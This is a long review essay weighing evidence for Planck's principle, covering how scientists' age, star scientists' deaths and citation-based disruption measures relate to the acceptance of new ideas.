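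Other researchers have mostly failed to confirm Sulloway's claim about birth order. Jeremy Freese, Brian Powell and Lala Carr Steelman (1999), in "Rebel Without a Cause or Effect", tested it on 24 measures of social attitudes in a survey of almost 2,000 American adults and found no support. Julia Rohrer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle (2015) examined more than 20,000 people in the United States, Britain and Germany and found no meaningful effect of birth order on broad personality traits, including imagination, though firstborns scored slightly higher on intelligence tests. These studies concern ordinary people's attitudes and personalities, so they undermine Sulloway's explanation more than his historical numbers. Frederic Townsend tried to reproduce those numbers from the sources and reported that he could not, though Sulloway rejected his methods. Sulloway's result is large and depends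 on judgements about who accepted what, so it needs to be checked by independent coders working from a public list before anyone relies on it.

Studies of new fields measure who chooses to work in them, which is different from who accepts a theory. In "Youth and Scientific Innovation" (1993), Michael Rappa and Koenraad Debackere examined the role of young scientists in the growth of neural-network research, which revived in the 1980s after years out of favour. A doctoral student who picks neural networks has usually never rejected them, and a professor of 55 who stays with another method may think that neural networks work well. A fast-growing field will also fill up with young people whatever older scientists think of it, because students have to choose a subject anyway, while professors would have to abandon one.

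The same caution applies to newer work that tracks the spread of ideas through very large collections of papers. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* uses the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946 to identify new ideas, and finds that younger researchers' papers are more often among the first to build on them. The combination most likely to try a newer idea, however, is a young first author with a more experienced last author, who in biomedicine usually heads the laboratory. Stefano Bianchini, Moritz Müller and Pierre Pelletier (2023) studied the spread of artificial intelligence through the sciences in publications from 1980 to 2020. They found that the scientists who pioneered it in their own disciplines tended to have both early-career collaborators and collaborators already experienced with the technique. Both results suggest that comparing old and young individuals leaves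 something out, since a senior scientist can adopt an idea by taking on a student who knows it. But most new ideas in biomedicine are reagents, genes or procedures that nobody opposes, so slower uptake among older researchers may reflect habit or specialisation rather than resistance.

The most useful recent contribution is a method, and its inventors tried it on novels. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, suggest that studies of Planck's principle disagree partly because some measure only newcomers and others only departures. They divide any change in a community's average into three parts with an equation adapted from evolutionary biology:

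*R* × change in average = *i*(*N* − *A*) − *e*(*L* − *A*) + *rD*

Here *A* is the starting average, *N* the average among newcomers, *L* the average among leavers and *D* the average change among those who stay. *R* is the ratio of the new population to the old, and *i*, *e* and *r* are the newcomers, leavers and stayers as fractions of the original population.

In the earlier invented field of 100 scientists, 50 opponents converted and 30 accepting newcomers replaced 30 opponents, so the number of accepters rose from 10 to 90. The newcomers contribute 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.27 to this change, the leavers contribute −0.3 × (0 − 0.1) = 0.03, and conversion contributes 0.7 × 50/70 = 0.50, for a total of 0.80. Replacement still accounts for 30 percentage points, but only 3 of them come from the deaths of opponents, because removing opponents from a field where nine in ten people are opponents barely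 moves the average. The other 27 come from the newcomers' acceptance of the theory.

The method was applied to the topics of 23,162 works of fiction by 6,177 authors, published between 1850 and 1940. Turnover of authors accounted for more of the change in topics than authors changing their subjects did, and arrivals had almost twice the effect of departures. In simulations, the difference between arrivals and departures came from the unequal lengths of authors' careers. These results are weak evidence about physicists, because no experiment can prove a novelist's choice of subject wrong. To use the method on a science, a researcher would need the position of every active member in each period and the dates when each entered and left. Most of the age studies collected less than that, but data like McCann's and Messeri's come fairly close.

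### Whether established scientists are slower

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) write in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that tests have given "little empirical support" to the claim that established scientists take longer than newcomers to accept revolutionary theories. They cite work by Hull's group, work by Levin's group, and Geoffrey Gorham's 1991 article, *Planck's principle and Jeans's conversion*. The first two works concern British scientists and Darwin. The third is about one physicist's conversion, which can disprove a universal law but cannot show how often older scientists convert. Their statement is therefore based on one episode and one man, although other evidence was available, and some of it would have helped their case.

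| Count | Theory | People counted | Result for age or seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCann, 1978 | Oxygen | French and British chemists | First French converts middle-aged; younger chemists readier after 1785 |
| Hull and colleagues, 1978 | Evolution of species | 67 British scientists | Holdouts almost ten years older; no link with speed among those who converted by 1869 |
| Diamond, 1980 | Cliometrics | 117 economic historians | Younger more likely to practise it; under 10% of variance |
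| Stewart, 1986 | Continental drift, to the 1950s | Earth scientists | More publications, more hostility |
| Messeri, 1988 | Plate tectonics | 96 North American earth scientists | Early adopters about 20 career years older; reversed after 1966 |
| Levin and colleagues, 1995 | Evolution of species | 78 scientists | No influence found, 1859–69 |

Azoulay and colleagues are right if they mean that age does not decide who accepts a new theory. No count shows that it does, and Messeri's findings on early adopters contradict the idea. They go too far if they mean that the tests found no effect of age. Diamond found a significant difference in the direction Planck would expect, Hull's group found that holdouts were older, and both McCann and Messeri found that younger scientists were ahead in accepting a theory once it had become respectable. A review by Benjamin Jones and colleagues, quoted by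 Sobchuk and Beheim, calls the evidence "more generally mixed", which fits the table better. Being established is also different from being old. Stewart's count of publications is the closest measure of how established scientists were, and it showed that the more established were more hostile, though perhaps for good reasons.

The time scientists took to accept a theory matters more than the counts for testing the claim that new theories win because older opponents die and younger scientists replace them. Messeri pointed out that scientists usually adopt even revolutionary theories in less time than one generation takes to succeed another. The acceptance of evolution in the Darwinian decade and of continental drift in the late 1960s both support this. However, he measures from when a theory begins to spread. For continental drift, that leaves out about forty years in which the opponents'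 age hardly mattered, because young scientists rejected the theory too.

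## What happens to a field when an eminent scientist dies

Counts of who accepted a theory cannot easily separate a scientist's influence from age and experience. The death of an eminent scientist in mid-career helps to separate them, because the field loses that person's influence while everyone else's age and training stay the same. Azoulay and colleagues used 452 such deaths to test whether a small field changes after its star dies. People who say that research has proved Planck right usually mean this study. It bears mainly on gatekeeping, rather than the other claims made in Planck's name, because it measures who publishes in a field and not what anyone believes.

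### Finding a star's subfields

Azoulay and colleagues listed 12,935 star scientists in academic biomedical research in the United States, about 5 per cent of the profession, including some younger scientists who had won major early-career awards. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while they were still publishing or holding grants. On average, they died at 61, had published 138 papers and had received $16.6 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. About half died after a long illness and 41 per cent suddenly.

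The researchers then identified the subfields each star had been active in, without relying on anyone's judgement. In biomedicine, the last author on a paper is normally the head of the laboratory. For each paper on which a star was last author in the five years before death, an algorithm in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database, found articles with similar titles, abstracts and subject keywords. Each set counts as one subfield. The algorithm does not use citations or collaborations, which matters because the study measures both.

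Ira Herskowitz, a biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. He was the last author of 12 papers published from 1998 to 2002, so he accounts for 12 subfields. One of those papers, published in *Science* in 1998, described which genes yeast cells switch on as they form spores. The algorithm found 72 related articles, some older and some newer, and eight of them had a past or present collaborator of Herskowitz as an author.

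A subfield in this study is much smaller than what most scientists would call a field. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields between them, and the average subfield contained 76 articles by the time the star died. Half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same star had no articles in common.

### Comparing them with subfields whose star lived

Azoulay and colleagues needed to compare these subfields with similar ones in which the star had not died, because a simple count of papers before and after each death would include changes that would have happened anyway. Most of the related articles the algorithm finds were published close to the date of the original paper, so nearly every subfield built this way grows, peaks and then shrinks.

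To find comparison subfields, the researchers looked for papers from the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and citations, whose last author was a living star of about the same age as the one who had died. The yeast paper had ten matches, all from *Science* in 1998. One was a study of the hepatitis C virus by Alan Perelson, who had finished his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. The researchers then used the algorithm to build a subfield around each matching paper, and gave that subfield the date of the death it was matched to. This produced 31,142 comparison subfields.

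The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group that something happened to with the change in a similar group over the same period. Here the changes are proportional. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists who had never worked with the star publish 5 papers a year in each kind of subfield before the death. Afterwards they publish 2.7 a year where the star died and 2.5 where the star lived. The estimated effect of the death is an 8 per cent increase, because 2.7 is 8 per cent more than the 2.5 they would have published if both kinds of subfield had shrunk equally. The real data look much like this, so a "rise" in this study mostly means a smaller decline.

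The full equation is

expected papers = exp(*β*₀ + *β*₁ × After + *β*₂ × After × Treated + subfield age + calendar year + subfield)

"After" is 1 in the years after the death, or after the borrowed date in a comparison subfield, and 0 before. "Treated" is 1 for subfields that lost their star and 0 for the rest. *β*₁ measures any change that both groups share around that date, and *β*₂ measures the extra change where the star died. The last three terms account for the usual growth and decline of a subfield, the general increase in publishing, and lasting differences between subfields. The formula exp(*β*₂) − 1 converts *β*₂ into a percentage.

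All of this assumes that the two groups would have followed the same path if nobody had died. Nobody can check that directly, but the best available sign that it's true is that the groups followed similar paths in the years before the deaths.

### The collaborators' losses

After a star's death, the star's past collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison subfields. Everyone else published 8.6 per cent more, with a margin of error running from about 2.5 to 15 per cent. Both figures exclude the star's own papers. NIH grants also fell by 23 per cent for collaborators and rose by 12 per cent for others. Both effects grew over the following years and showed no sign of fading.

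The total number of papers rose by 5.2 per cent, but this estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that includes zero. It is positive because collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers. Their losses reduced the total by about 2.3 per cent, while other scientists' gains increased it by about 7.6 per cent. Azoulay and colleagues say that the collaborators' decline largely offset the additional papers, but on these figures it offset less than a third of them. By contrast, a summary by the American Economic Association reports that the subfields grew by about 7 per cent, and quotes Azoulay as saying, "It's not a revolution."

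Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang had already found in *Superstar Extinction* (2010) that when a star died suddenly, the coauthors' quality-adjusted publication output suffered a lasting fall of 5 to 8 per cent. That study covered the coauthors of 112 stars. The fall is much smaller than the 20.7 per cent in the later study, probably because the earlier study counted everything a coauthor published and the later one counted only papers in the star's subfields. Collaborators seem to have made up part of the loss by working on other subjects.

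The 2010 estimate changed considerably before publication. An early draft, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2007), reported a fall of 8 to 18 per cent based on 137 stars. A later draft, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), reported a fall of 5 to 10 per cent based on 161. The published estimate is the most trustworthy of the three because its sample left out every star whose colleagues could have expected the death.

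The coauthors appear to have lost a source of ideas. Azoulay and colleagues found that output fell most among coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's. It fell no more among the star's former trainees than among other coauthors. Nor did it fall more among coauthors of stars with good connections at the NIH, who should have lost the most if stars had helped their collaborators mainly through their influence.

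Collaborators also seem to disperse whether or not the star dies. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2011) examined 21 sudden deaths. In the five years before a death, the star and collaborators had about 28 working links, including the star's own. In the five years after it, the collaborators had fewer than 5 among themselves. The circles of living stars broke up to a similar degree over the same length of time, and fewer than one in five scientific collaborations last more than a year anyway. However, 21 deaths are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and one of the study's two tests checked only whether each change fell within the range among living stars, which almost any change would.

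### Who moved in

The 2019 study's most striking result is about highly cited papers. The table ranks papers by non-collaborators against all biomedical papers published in the same year.

| Citation rank | Coefficient | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −0.028 | −3%, not significant |
| Second quarter | 0.008 | +1%, not significant |
| Third quarter | 0.031 | +3%, not significant |
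| 75th to 95th percentile | 0.125 | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | 0.232 | +26% |
| Top 1 per cent | 0.320 | +38% |

The whole increase is in papers that were later cited more than most. The 38 per cent figure has a margin of error from about 17 to 61 per cent. Before the star died, non-collaborators had published an average of only 1.3 papers of this rank per subfield. If they would otherwise have published about as many again, the increase amounts to about half a paper per subfield.

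Most of the additional papers came from outsiders. Azoulay and colleagues measured how much of each author's earlier work lay in the star's subfields. In the appendix to the 2018 version of their study, they report that papers by established scientists who had never published in those subfields rose by 12 per cent, and papers by those who had done a little work there rose by 10 per cent. Scientists who had already been working heavily on the star's topics published no more than before, although they were the star's closest competitors and would be expected to gain the most if stars hold down their rivals.

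The typical outsider already had a career in another subfield. Scientists publishing their first paper wrote only about 1 per cent of the articles. Their output rose by an estimated 8 per cent, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could be anywhere from a fall of 8 per cent to a rise of 27 per cent. There is little sign here of the young people Planck described, who grow up with a theory.

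The outsiders worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on different literature. The number of papers on topics close to the star's original article rose by about 10 per cent, while the rise in papers on more distant topics was too small to distinguish from zero. The number of papers that cited nothing from within the subfield rose by 14 per cent, while the number that cited any work from within it did not rise. Papers that relied on recent references also increased, but those that relied on old ones did not.

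The number of papers that cited the star also rose, by 8 per cent, about half the increase among papers that didn't, so the newcomers did not necessarily reject the star's work. They usually did not overturn earlier work either. The disruption index measures whether later papers cite a paper without also citing the works it built on. The increase was among papers in the middle of the index's range, with none among the most disruptive.

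### Why they had stayed away

Perhaps the stars had been keeping outsiders out, but if so, few did it from an official position. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and another three edited journals. The number of editors is probably too low, because the study identified them by how many editorials they had written. When Azoulay and colleagues checked 50 stars who had written none, one was an editor. At that rate the sample would contain about nine more, which is still too few to explain the results.

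But a star doesn't need a seat on a panel to block other researchers. Journals send manuscripts to anonymous referees, and the leading figure in a subfield is an obvious choice. A star can also advise a colleague against hiring someone. The study has no data on refereeing or hiring advice, so it shows that formal gatekeeping by stars was rare but can't rule out these other ways of blocking people.

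Azoulay and colleagues think the stars' eminence was enough to deter outsiders. To test this, they split the sample in half on each of four measures of eminence and estimated the rise in non-collaborators' papers in each half.

| Measure of eminence | Less eminent half | More eminent half |
|---|---|---|
| Career publications | +6% | +12% |
| Citations | +4% | +13% |
| NIH funding | +1% | +18% |
| Star's share of the subfield's papers | +7% | +13% |

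The rise is larger in the more eminent half on every measure. But by a rough calculation from the published standard errors, only for funding is the difference between the halves too large to be easily explained by chance.

This kind of deterrence does not require anyone to behave badly. A star with a large laboratory and millions of dollars in grants will probably finish any promising experiment first, so a sensible outsider works on something else. Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) quotes the philosopher Kevin Zollman, who distrusts the saying about funerals. When a journal has rejected your paper, he says, "It's very comforting to imagine there's some evildoer behind the scenes."

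Some evidence suggests that outsiders were avoiding a strong competitor. For the most cited stars, the 2018 appendix compares subfields where the star's papers drew on newer work than other people's with subfields where they drew on older work. The rise was 17 per cent where the star was ahead and 12 per cent where the star was behind. When the comparison used newer combinations of keywords instead, the figures were 18 and 10 per cent. If stars had been holding their subfields to outdated ideas, one would expect a larger rise where they were behind. However, the gaps are small compared with their margins of error, and another comparison is less favourable to the stars. The rise was about twice as large in subfields where activity had been slowing before the death as in those where it had been picking up.

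### Whether the survivors guard the field

A star's collaborators may continue to limit outsiders' entry into the subfield after the star dies. Among the more cited half of the stars, papers by non-collaborators rose by 14 per cent where few or none of the star's collaborators had recently sat on an NIH panel. Where more of them had, such papers fell by an estimated 7 per cent, which is not distinguishable from zero. The rise was also larger where collaborators had written fewer editorials (16 per cent against 9) and where they held a smaller share of the subfield's NIH funding (19 per cent against 9).

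The same seems to be true of close-knit subfields. Outsiders entered less where the articles covered very similar topics, where a larger share of the references went to other articles in the subfield, and where coauthors tended to work with each other's coauthors. Azoulay and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. None of these three differences is statistically significant, and the differences for panels, editorials and funding are not always significant either.

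The evidence for gatekeeping may be weaker still, because the pattern does not hold for the less cited half of the stars. In their subfields, the appendix shows a rise of 16 per cent where more collaborators had sat on NIH panels and no change where few or none had. The estimates for editorials and funding are also reversed, though by less. If surviving collaborators generally acted as gatekeepers, one would expect at least a weaker version of the same pattern in both halves. Perhaps collaborators defend only subfields worth defending, but nobody proposed this before seeing the results.

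All of these comparisons, including those by eminence, are correlations. The timing of a star's death is largely random, but stars with collaborators on NIH panels are not a random group. Their subfields may be older, richer or more crowded than others, and any of those differences could affect how many outsiders enter. Azoulay and colleagues say this, though press accounts of the study tend to leave it out.

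### How firm the main result is

The 8.6 per cent rise comes mostly from deaths that people expected. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 14 per cent when the star died after a long illness, but when the star died suddenly they rose by 3 per cent, which is not distinguishable from zero. This weakens the evidence, because sudden deaths are a cleaner test. During a long illness, a star can choose successors, a laboratory can wind down, and colleagues can change their plans.

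The number of outsiders' papers in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by similar amounts after both kinds of death, 36 per cent after sudden deaths and 40 per cent after expected ones. The difference between the two is among papers with few citations, whose number fell after sudden deaths. The finding that outsiders published more very highly cited papers is therefore more secure than the finding that they published more papers overall.

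The size of the rise also depends on the method of analysis. With only one comparison subfield for each real one, it is 5 per cent and no longer statistically significant. With broader subfields it is 13 per cent. If all of a star's subfields are combined into one, it is 28 per cent, according to the 2018 appendix. That is more than three times the main estimate of 8.6 per cent, though the published article describes the combined results as quite similar to the main ones. The estimate is positive every time, which is reassuring, but 8.6 per cent is not a precise measurement. Azoulay and colleagues also considered whether the stress of fending off challengers might have killed some of the stars. When they left out the 14 per cent who had died of heart attacks, the rise became slightly larger.

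The finding that fits Planck's principle least well is that papers by non-collaborators rose by 11 per cent when the star died before 61, but by only 1 per cent when the star died at 61 or older. The difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that a field's oldest members hold it back until they die. Outsiders may already have begun to enter the subfields of stars close to retirement, in which case the stars' deaths would have changed little.

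### More papers, and whether they were better

It is unclear whether science as a whole gained anything. Azoulay and colleagues argue that outsiders wrote the additional papers instead of papers they would have written elsewhere. Their evidence is that scientists working on related topics did not publish more in total after a star's death. But that analysis includes only people who had published in the star's subfields while the star was alive. According to the appendix, it had to leave out those who entered afterwards. These newcomers wrote most of the additional papers. The argument is plausible, since a researcher's time is limited, but the study did not test it on the newcomers.

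The conclusions became more cautious before publication. The 2018 abstract says that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". The published abstract omits this claim, and the article calls the consequences for society ambiguous. A dominant figure may help a young field by getting everyone to use the same methods, and the prospect of leading a field may encourage people to take risks. The outsiders were also unusually likely to become stars themselves, and some of them will presumably deter later outsiders.

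Citations are also an imperfect guide to quality. They measure attention, which a star's death may redirect for reasons unrelated to merit. Once the star stops producing new papers, researchers who would have cited those papers have to cite someone else's. A field can produce many papers and still be wrong, as the hundreds of papers on polywater showed.

The study provides even less evidence about whether anyone resisted a correct theory, because it did not record what the stars believed, whether the outsiders disagreed with them, or who turned out to be right. A yeast biologist might avoid Herskowitz's topic without disagreeing with anything he published. Lab Manager's *New Science Blooms after Star Researchers Die, Study Finds* reports that the researchers knew they were extending Planck's idea to a different setting. Planck was writing about a dispute over fundamental theory, while they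 studied what Kuhn called normal science, the routine work within an accepted paradigm.

### Deaths and departures elsewhere

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to other sciences. They expect insiders to take over in fields that need expensive shared equipment, such as particle physics, because insiders control access to it. In fields where people work alone or in very small groups, a death may have less effect on who can enter the field.

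Other studies of deaths have mostly followed the surviving collaborators. Alexander Oettl's 2012 study of immunologists used the acknowledgements in papers to identify scientists who often helped their colleagues. The quality of coauthors' work declined after a helpful scientist died, but did not change noticeably after the death of a productive scientist who was not known for helping. Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell (2018) found that American inventors earned and patented less for years after a co-inventor died young. Like *Superstar Extinction*, both studies suggest that collaborators lose something they cannot easily replace.

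An eminent scientist's ideas can also do well after the scientist dies. Pierre Azoulay, Michael Wahlen and Ezra Zuckerman Sivan (2019) compared the papers of 720 eminent life scientists who had died with similar papers by living ones. The dead scientists' papers gained citations, apparently because friends and colleagues worked to keep their memory alive. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fields abandon a leader's views once the leader dies.

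After 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities. The economist Fabian Waldinger used these dismissals, rather than deaths, to study how losing colleagues affected those who stayed. In a 2012 paper on physicists, chemists and mathematicians, he found no sign that those who lost eminent colleagues in their own department published less. In an earlier paper on mathematics, he found that doctoral students did worse in departments that had lost their best professors. Neither paper shows whether outsiders moved into the vacated subjects, and any such movement would be difficult to interpret because the dismissals coincided with a dictatorship and were followed by a war.

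Stars leave a field far more often by retiring than by dying, but the effects of retirement are harder to measure. Scientists have some choice about when they retire, and some may go because their field is already moving away from them, so a change seen after a retirement may have helped cause the retirement. Retired stars can also keep refereeing papers and advising former students, so retirement would be a weaker test of what happens when a star's influence disappears.

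## Citation records of how scientists' work changes with age

Unlike the studies of the deaths of star scientists, citation records can show how scientists' work changes while they are still publishing, and they cover ordinary researchers as well as stars. In the largest study of this kind, *Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation* (*Science*, May 2026), Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans followed 12.5 million scientists who had each published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020. They found that as careers lengthen, scientists' papers become more novel but less disruptive.

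Newspapers and magazines took this as support for Planck's principle. A month later, the sociologists Larrègue and Gingras (2026) objected in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that the measure used for the second finding records how people cite and has little to do with new ideas. Their criticism is mostly sound, though it weakens some of the findings more than others.

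### Novelty and the disruption index

Cui and colleagues count a paper as novel if its references link areas of research that earlier papers had not connected. A paper in the early 1980s that cited research on both metallurgy and Penrose tilings would probably have counted as novel.

Disruption depends on what later authors do with the paper. The idea is that when a new theory replaces an old one, people cite the new work and stop citing what it was built on. To calculate the disruption index *D* for a paper, one sorts later papers into three groups and counts them:

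*D* = (*n*ᵢ − *n*ⱼ) / (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ + *n*ₖ)

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *n*ⱼ the number that cite both, and *n*ₖ the number that cite its references but not the paper. The result lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose six later papers cite a paper but none of its references, two cite both the paper and some of its references, and twelve cite only the references. Then *D* = (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 12) = 0.2. If the database were missing the last twelve papers, *D* would be 4/8, or 0.5, even though the paper and people's opinion of it would be the same. A paper that cites nothing, or whose references are all missing from the database, gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it.

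### What changes over a career

Cui and colleagues studied 64,385 scientists with careers of at least forty years. In every field they examined, the chance of producing a paper among the most disruptive 10 per cent fell sharply with career age. Larrègue and Gingras put that chance at about 25 per cent early in a career. Novelty rose with career age, which Wu attributes in Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's magazine, to older scientists having more knowledge to combine. These opposite trends may explain why earlier research on age and creativity gave mixed results.

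Scientists also cite older work as they age. According to Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, their references get older by an average of about one month for each year of their career. Cui and colleagues call this the "nostalgia effect". *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, an earlier working paper by three of those four researchers (Cui, Wu and Evans), breaks the increase down by field for about a million scientists with careers of twenty years or more.

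| Field | Average age of references at start of career | Increase per career year |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 12.7 years | 1.7 months |
| Social sciences | 9.9 years | 1.2 months |
| Chemistry | 8.8 years | 1.3 months |
| Medicine | 8.6 years | 0.5 months |
| Biology | 8.4 years | 0.9 months |
| Computer science | 7.1 years | 1.2 months |

In the working paper, the average age of scientists' references rises by only about a month a year, from eight years to twelve over a forty-year career. If a scientist read nothing new after their first paper, it would rise by twelve months a year, from eight years to forty-eight. Most scientists therefore keep up with most of the new literature and fall behind slowly. Mathematicians cite older work than anyone else in the table, presumably because a correct proof stays correct, so old references are not a sign of a closed mind.

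The rise was faster for scientists whose most cited paper came in the first five years of their careers than for those whose most cited paper came after twenty years. This looks more like an effect of commitment to a successful line of work than of age, since scientists who succeeded early were no older than others at the same career stage.

Pittwire also reports that the paper a scientist cites most often over a career typically came out two years before the scientist's own first publication. Wu sees this as lasting attachment to the ideas of one's youth, but it also partly reflects how long each paper has been available to cite. A scientist who starts in 1980 and retires in 2020 has forty years to cite a paper from 1978 but only ten to cite one from 2010. Even a scientist with no favourites would probably cite an early paper most.

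Senior scientists also seem to lead other people to cite older work. Cui and colleagues examined citation patterns within research groups and compared the references in preprints (papers posted before peer review) with those in the published versions. They concluded that older scientists, both as laboratory heads and as reviewers, push younger colleagues towards older work. Wu says he does this himself by recommending twenty-year-old papers on network theory to his students.

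This is evidence of influence, but only weak evidence of gatekeeping. A reviewer who asks for a paper from 1985 may be correcting an omission, since older scientists are more likely than younger ones to remember such papers. Authors also add references on their own when they revise. The comparison requires a published version, so it leaves out preprints that reviewers kept from ever being published, which matter most for Planck's principle.

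### Whether the index measures new ideas

Larrègue and Gingras mainly object that nobody has shown why citing a paper without its references should mean that the paper replaced them. Authors cite for many reasons, including courtesy and persuasion, and they may leave out a paper's references because they never read them. The index also doesn't require a paper to have had any influence. If only three later papers cite the paper or its references, two citing the paper alone and one citing both, *D* is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Three papers aren't enough to show a scientific revolution, yet Cui and colleagues wrote that the index could "operationalize Kuhnian paradigm shift".

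The top-ranked countries illustrate the same point more vividly. Cui and colleagues had reported that countries with younger scientists, such as China and India, tend to produce more disruptive work than the United States or Britain. Their graph did not label the countries with the highest scores. Larrègue and Gingras added those labels from the published data for 2010.

| Country | Papers with a positive disruption index | Rank |
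|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 57.5% | 1 |
| Nigeria | 56% | 2 |
| India | 34.3% | 26 |
| China | 26.9% | 66 |

Authors had an average career age of 5.2 years in Iraq, 5.5 in Nigeria and 5.4 in China, so differences in career age cannot explain why Iraq and Nigeria scored twice as high as China. The ten highest-scoring countries averaged 2,608 authors, compared with 40,348 for the ten lowest. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may reflect the citing habits of small or poorly funded research systems, or the replacement of international references with local ones.

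Incomplete databases are another possible cause. Cui and colleagues used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of publications that leaves out references to works it does not list, as Larrègue and Gingras note in another context. If a Nigerian paper cites reports and regional journals that OpenAlex doesn't list, the catalogue also omits later papers' citations of them. The counts *n*ⱼ and *n*ₖ are then too low and *D* is too high, as with the twelve missing papers in the example.

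The ranking almost completely undermines the claims about countries, but it weakens the finding about careers less, because citing habits and database coverage vary greatly between countries and much less between one scientist's early and late papers. Still, a change in citations over a career may reflect something other than new ideas, such as a change in the size of the scientist's team or the kind of paper he or she writes.

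In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) found that average disruption scores fell by about 15 percentile points between 1945 and 2010, even after they excluded papers without references. They were responding to critics who attribute the fall to references missing from the records. Whether the fall is real or due to missing records, a scientist who worked from 1970 to 2010 wrote the early papers when scores were generally higher. Studying each generation separately, as the working paper does, cannot separate the effect of career age from that of the date, because the two rise together within a generation. That requires comparing beginners and veterans who publish at the same time. Baten (2025) comes closer to this comparison, finding that teams with more first-time authors score higher on disruption across periods, disciplines and team sizes. Calendar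 time is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The index has some connection with important work. Park and colleagues give an average of 0.131 for papers that won Nobel prizes, compared with 0.040 for papers in general. But Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, reviewed attempts to check the index against other evidence and found them inconclusive. They thought the index needed more work before anyone used it to evaluate research.

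The most useful attempt to explain what the index measures is *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (Fang and Evans, 2025), which shares an author with the *Science* paper. It divides citations into three types, according to what else the citing paper cites. A citation is "foundational" if the citing paper also cites more of the works that build on the cited paper than of the works the cited paper built on. It is "extensional" if the citing paper cites more of the latter. It is "generalizing" if the citing paper cites neither, usually because it uses something ready-made from elsewhere, such as a method or a program.

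Fang and Evans found that about 74 per cent of the citations that count as disruptive were generalizing. Two papers with high disruption scores show the difference. One introduced the gene-editing technique CRISPR and led to a Nobel prize. The other describes the history of ImageJ, a free program for analysing scientific images. Biologists who cite the ImageJ paper have mostly just used the program, so they have no reason to cite the paper's references, but they have not given up an older theory. Fang and Evans also found that their foundation index was better than the disruption index at picking out Nobel-winning papers.

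When Fang and Evans looked at career age again, older scientists' papers scored much lower on generalization but slightly higher on foundation. If this is right, the decline over a career is mainly in producing things that strangers can pick up and use, and the kind of work Kuhn had in mind does not decline at all. I would not put much weight on the slight rise, because these indices also depend on citations and Fang and Evans developed them by examining the data, without a preregistered plan. But the two results together are a serious problem for interpreting the fall in disruption as a fall in revolutionary ideas.

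### The end of mandatory retirement

Until 1994, American universities could make professors retire at 70. The change gave Cui and colleagues a natural experiment. Congress made it through a 1986 law that abolished mandatory retirement for most American workers but exempted tenured professors until the end of 1993. Steimer wrongly attributes the change to a Supreme Court ruling, as do Larrègue and Gingras.

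Cui and colleagues compared the references of American scientists with those of British scientists, whose universities could still set a retirement age. They concluded that the end of mandatory retirement at American universities caused scientists there to cite older literature. According to Larrègue and Gingras, the estimated difference is about 0.3 years and is statistically significant only for 1998 and 1999.

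The timing is a weak objection, because the new rule allowed a few more people to stay on each year, so one would expect the effect to be invisible at first and to appear near the end of the 1989 to 1999 study period. The size of the effect is harder to believe. If references age by one month per career year, an increase of 0.3 years means that by 1999 the average American author had aged 3.6 career years more than the average British one. Even a faculty that hired nobody and lost nobody after 1994 would have aged only five years by 1999. Professors over 70 could have produced such a large effect only by changing what many other people cited. Cui and colleagues think this happens, but the retirement data can't show it.

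Larrègue and Gingras also extended the series and found that the average age of references had been rising in both countries since long before 1994, with no visible jump afterwards. The comparison with Britain is meant to remove any rise that the two countries share, so this finding does not refute the claim. Two other results are stronger evidence against it. In the OpenAlex data, the countries began to diverge in about 1989, five years before the rule changed. In the Web of Science, a more carefully curated database, they hardly diverged, and references from 1995 to 2024 averaged 10 years old in the United States and 9.9 in Britain. This last comparison is imperfect, because Britain abolished its own default retirement age in 2011, but it leaves little reason to believe in a lasting effect.

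Retirement rules are only one reason why faculties have grown older. In *Why Has Science Become an Old Man's Game?*, Fons-Rosen, Gaulé and Hrendash (2023) studied American chemistry departments over fifty years and attributed the ageing mainly to slower hiring combined with later retirement. A department that hires fewer people may also be in a field with fewer new research topics, which would lead its members to cite older work whatever the retirement age.

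### Scientists who change fields

The averages hide large differences between scientists. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measured how readily 3 million scientists moved between fields. They counted the number of fields *F* in which a scientist had worked after *N* papers and fitted the relation

*F* ∝ *N*^β

A high β means the scientist keeps entering new fields. β was 0.72 for Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and computer science among other subjects, and 0.23 for the particle physicist Giovanni Abbiendi. At these values, going from one paper to a hundred multiplies the number of fields by about 27 for Simon and about 3 for Abbiendi.

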